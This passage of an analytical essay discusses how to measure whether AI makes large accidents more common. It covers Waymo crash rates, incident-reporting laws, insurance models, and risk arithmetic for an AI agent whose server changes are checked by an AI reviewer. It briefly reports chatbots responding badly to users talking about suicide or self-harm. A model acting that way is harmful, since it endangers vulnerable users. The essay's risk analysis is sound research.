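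The same method suggests that chatbots responded badly to American users' talk of suicide or self-harm in more conversations in 2025 than in 2024, but that the share of conversations about these subjects that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The method is inconclusive for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake scams, largely because nobody counts the attacks that fail.

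Applying this method once shows only whether a curve has risen or fallen. To detect a tilt, an analyst would have to apply it separately to small, medium and large events.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes crash rates at several levels of severity. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The crash rates for human drivers used for comparison come from police records in the same areas, adjusted for where the taxis drive.

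| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Any airbag opens | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo therefore had fewer small and large crashes than human drivers would have had, and the reduction was proportionally greater for large ones. Human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for each one that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo had about 60. Waymo's frequency–severity curve was lower and steeper, whereas the five-premise argument predicts a flatter curve.

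The percentages imply that Waymo had only three serious crashes. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten. Chance would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time, so the steeper slope is probably real. Earlier studies also found larger reductions for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, in which police-reported crashes fell by 55% and injury crashes by 80%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data for 25.3 million miles, in which property damage claims fell by 88% and injury claims by 92%.

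Waymo compiles its own figures, but from crashes it must report to the federal regulator. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The smallest crashes are hard to compare because human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes to the police, while Waymo must report even minor scrapes.

A more basic limit of car crash records is that one crash rarely harms more than a few people. AI makes larger accidents possible because a faulty update could cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake on the same afternoon. Miles driven don't measure exposure to this risk, since one update sent to a thousand cars is a single trial. If a fleet runs for five years without such a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6 failures a year, however far the cars have driven.

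### Are the largest losses growing?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the largest losses are rising. It contrasts an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2026, and warns that losses could become heavy-tailed.

The largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of losses, even if the curve keeps its shape. With α = 1, three times as many incidents make the typical largest loss three times as large. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly users of chatbots in the United States grew about sevenfold during 2024 and 2025, so larger record losses were likely anyway. *RiskNet* (2026) reports a power law for AI incidents, but for the number of news reports about each incident, which measures attention instead of harm.

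New reporting laws may not help much. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law on advanced AI uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Reports of such accidents alone would give only the most severe end of the curve. European rules on computer failures at financial firms are more promising because they have lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, and require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. If firms also had to state whether AI was involved, regulators could begin to draw separate curves for incidents with and without AI.

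Incident records can be nearly complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Those systems take reports from many groups of people, so one group may report an incident that another misses.

### Building the curve from models

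When there are too few accidents to count, analysts can calculate a frequency–severity curve from possible failures, as nuclear engineers did. Probabilistic risk assessment of an AI agent could use the same kind of event trees. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous change to a company's servers each year, an AI reviewer misses 10% of such changes, and attempts to reverse a missed change fail 5% of the time. A serious outage would then happen once every 200 years on average. But if the reviewer comes from the same model family and tends to make the same errors, it might miss 42% of the changes, as in the earlier example of a model and its checker, and an outage would happen about once every 48 years.

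The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are missing. An analyst would need the rate of dangerous errors in real use, the chance that each safeguard fails given that the previous one has failed, and the size of the resulting loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, uses records of cyberattacks and software outages to check that its types and sizes of loss are plausible, but explicitly not to estimate how often agents will cause claims.

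Expert judgement can replace missing data, but it is hard to turn into a frequency–severity curve. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they always occurred together, it could be as low as 10%. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By that standard, the cost of the 2021 Texas winter storm alone puts it in the same category as a war that kills millions.

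Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, instead derives the tail from a mathematical model. An AI system stays safe until some quantity, perhaps computing power or the intensity of attacks, passes a threshold. The main example works as follows:

1. Let d be the amount by which the quantity exceeds the threshold. Below the threshold, the loss is zero.
2. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, whose distance from the safe one grows as the square root of d.
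3. The loss grows as that distance to some power p, so it grows as d^(p/2).
4. In suitable units, the chance that the loss exceeds y is the chance that d exceeds y^(2/p).

With p = 2, the loss equals d. If the chance of exceeding d is e^-d, one crossing in 22,000 causes a loss above 10, compared with one in 11 if the chance is 1/(1 + d). The heavy tail in the second case comes entirely from the assumption about d.

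Perrier's theorem instead assumes that the loss is greatest just past the threshold. This gives a power law for almost any distribution of d, but it contradicts the square-root example and implies that a system that barely crosses the threshold does more harm than one that goes far beyond it. To apply either version to a real AI system, someone would have to identify the quantity, find its threshold and measure how much it varies. Perrier does not specify what the quantity represents.

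### How long a change could stay hidden

Waymo's record is good evidence against the claim that AI makes large accidents relatively more common wherever people use it. The records for finance, power grids and computing services can rule out only very large or very frequent effects.

Suppose AI lowered α for blackouts from 1 to 0.8. Blackouts at least 1,000 times the smallest recorded size would become four times as frequent relative to small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in α at the usual 95% confidence level, an analyst would need about 320 blackouts before the change and 320 after it. At the rate in the early North American record, one every 13 days, the second set would take more than 11 years to collect. The analyst would still have to show that AI caused the change, rather than weather, growing demand or a different way of counting.
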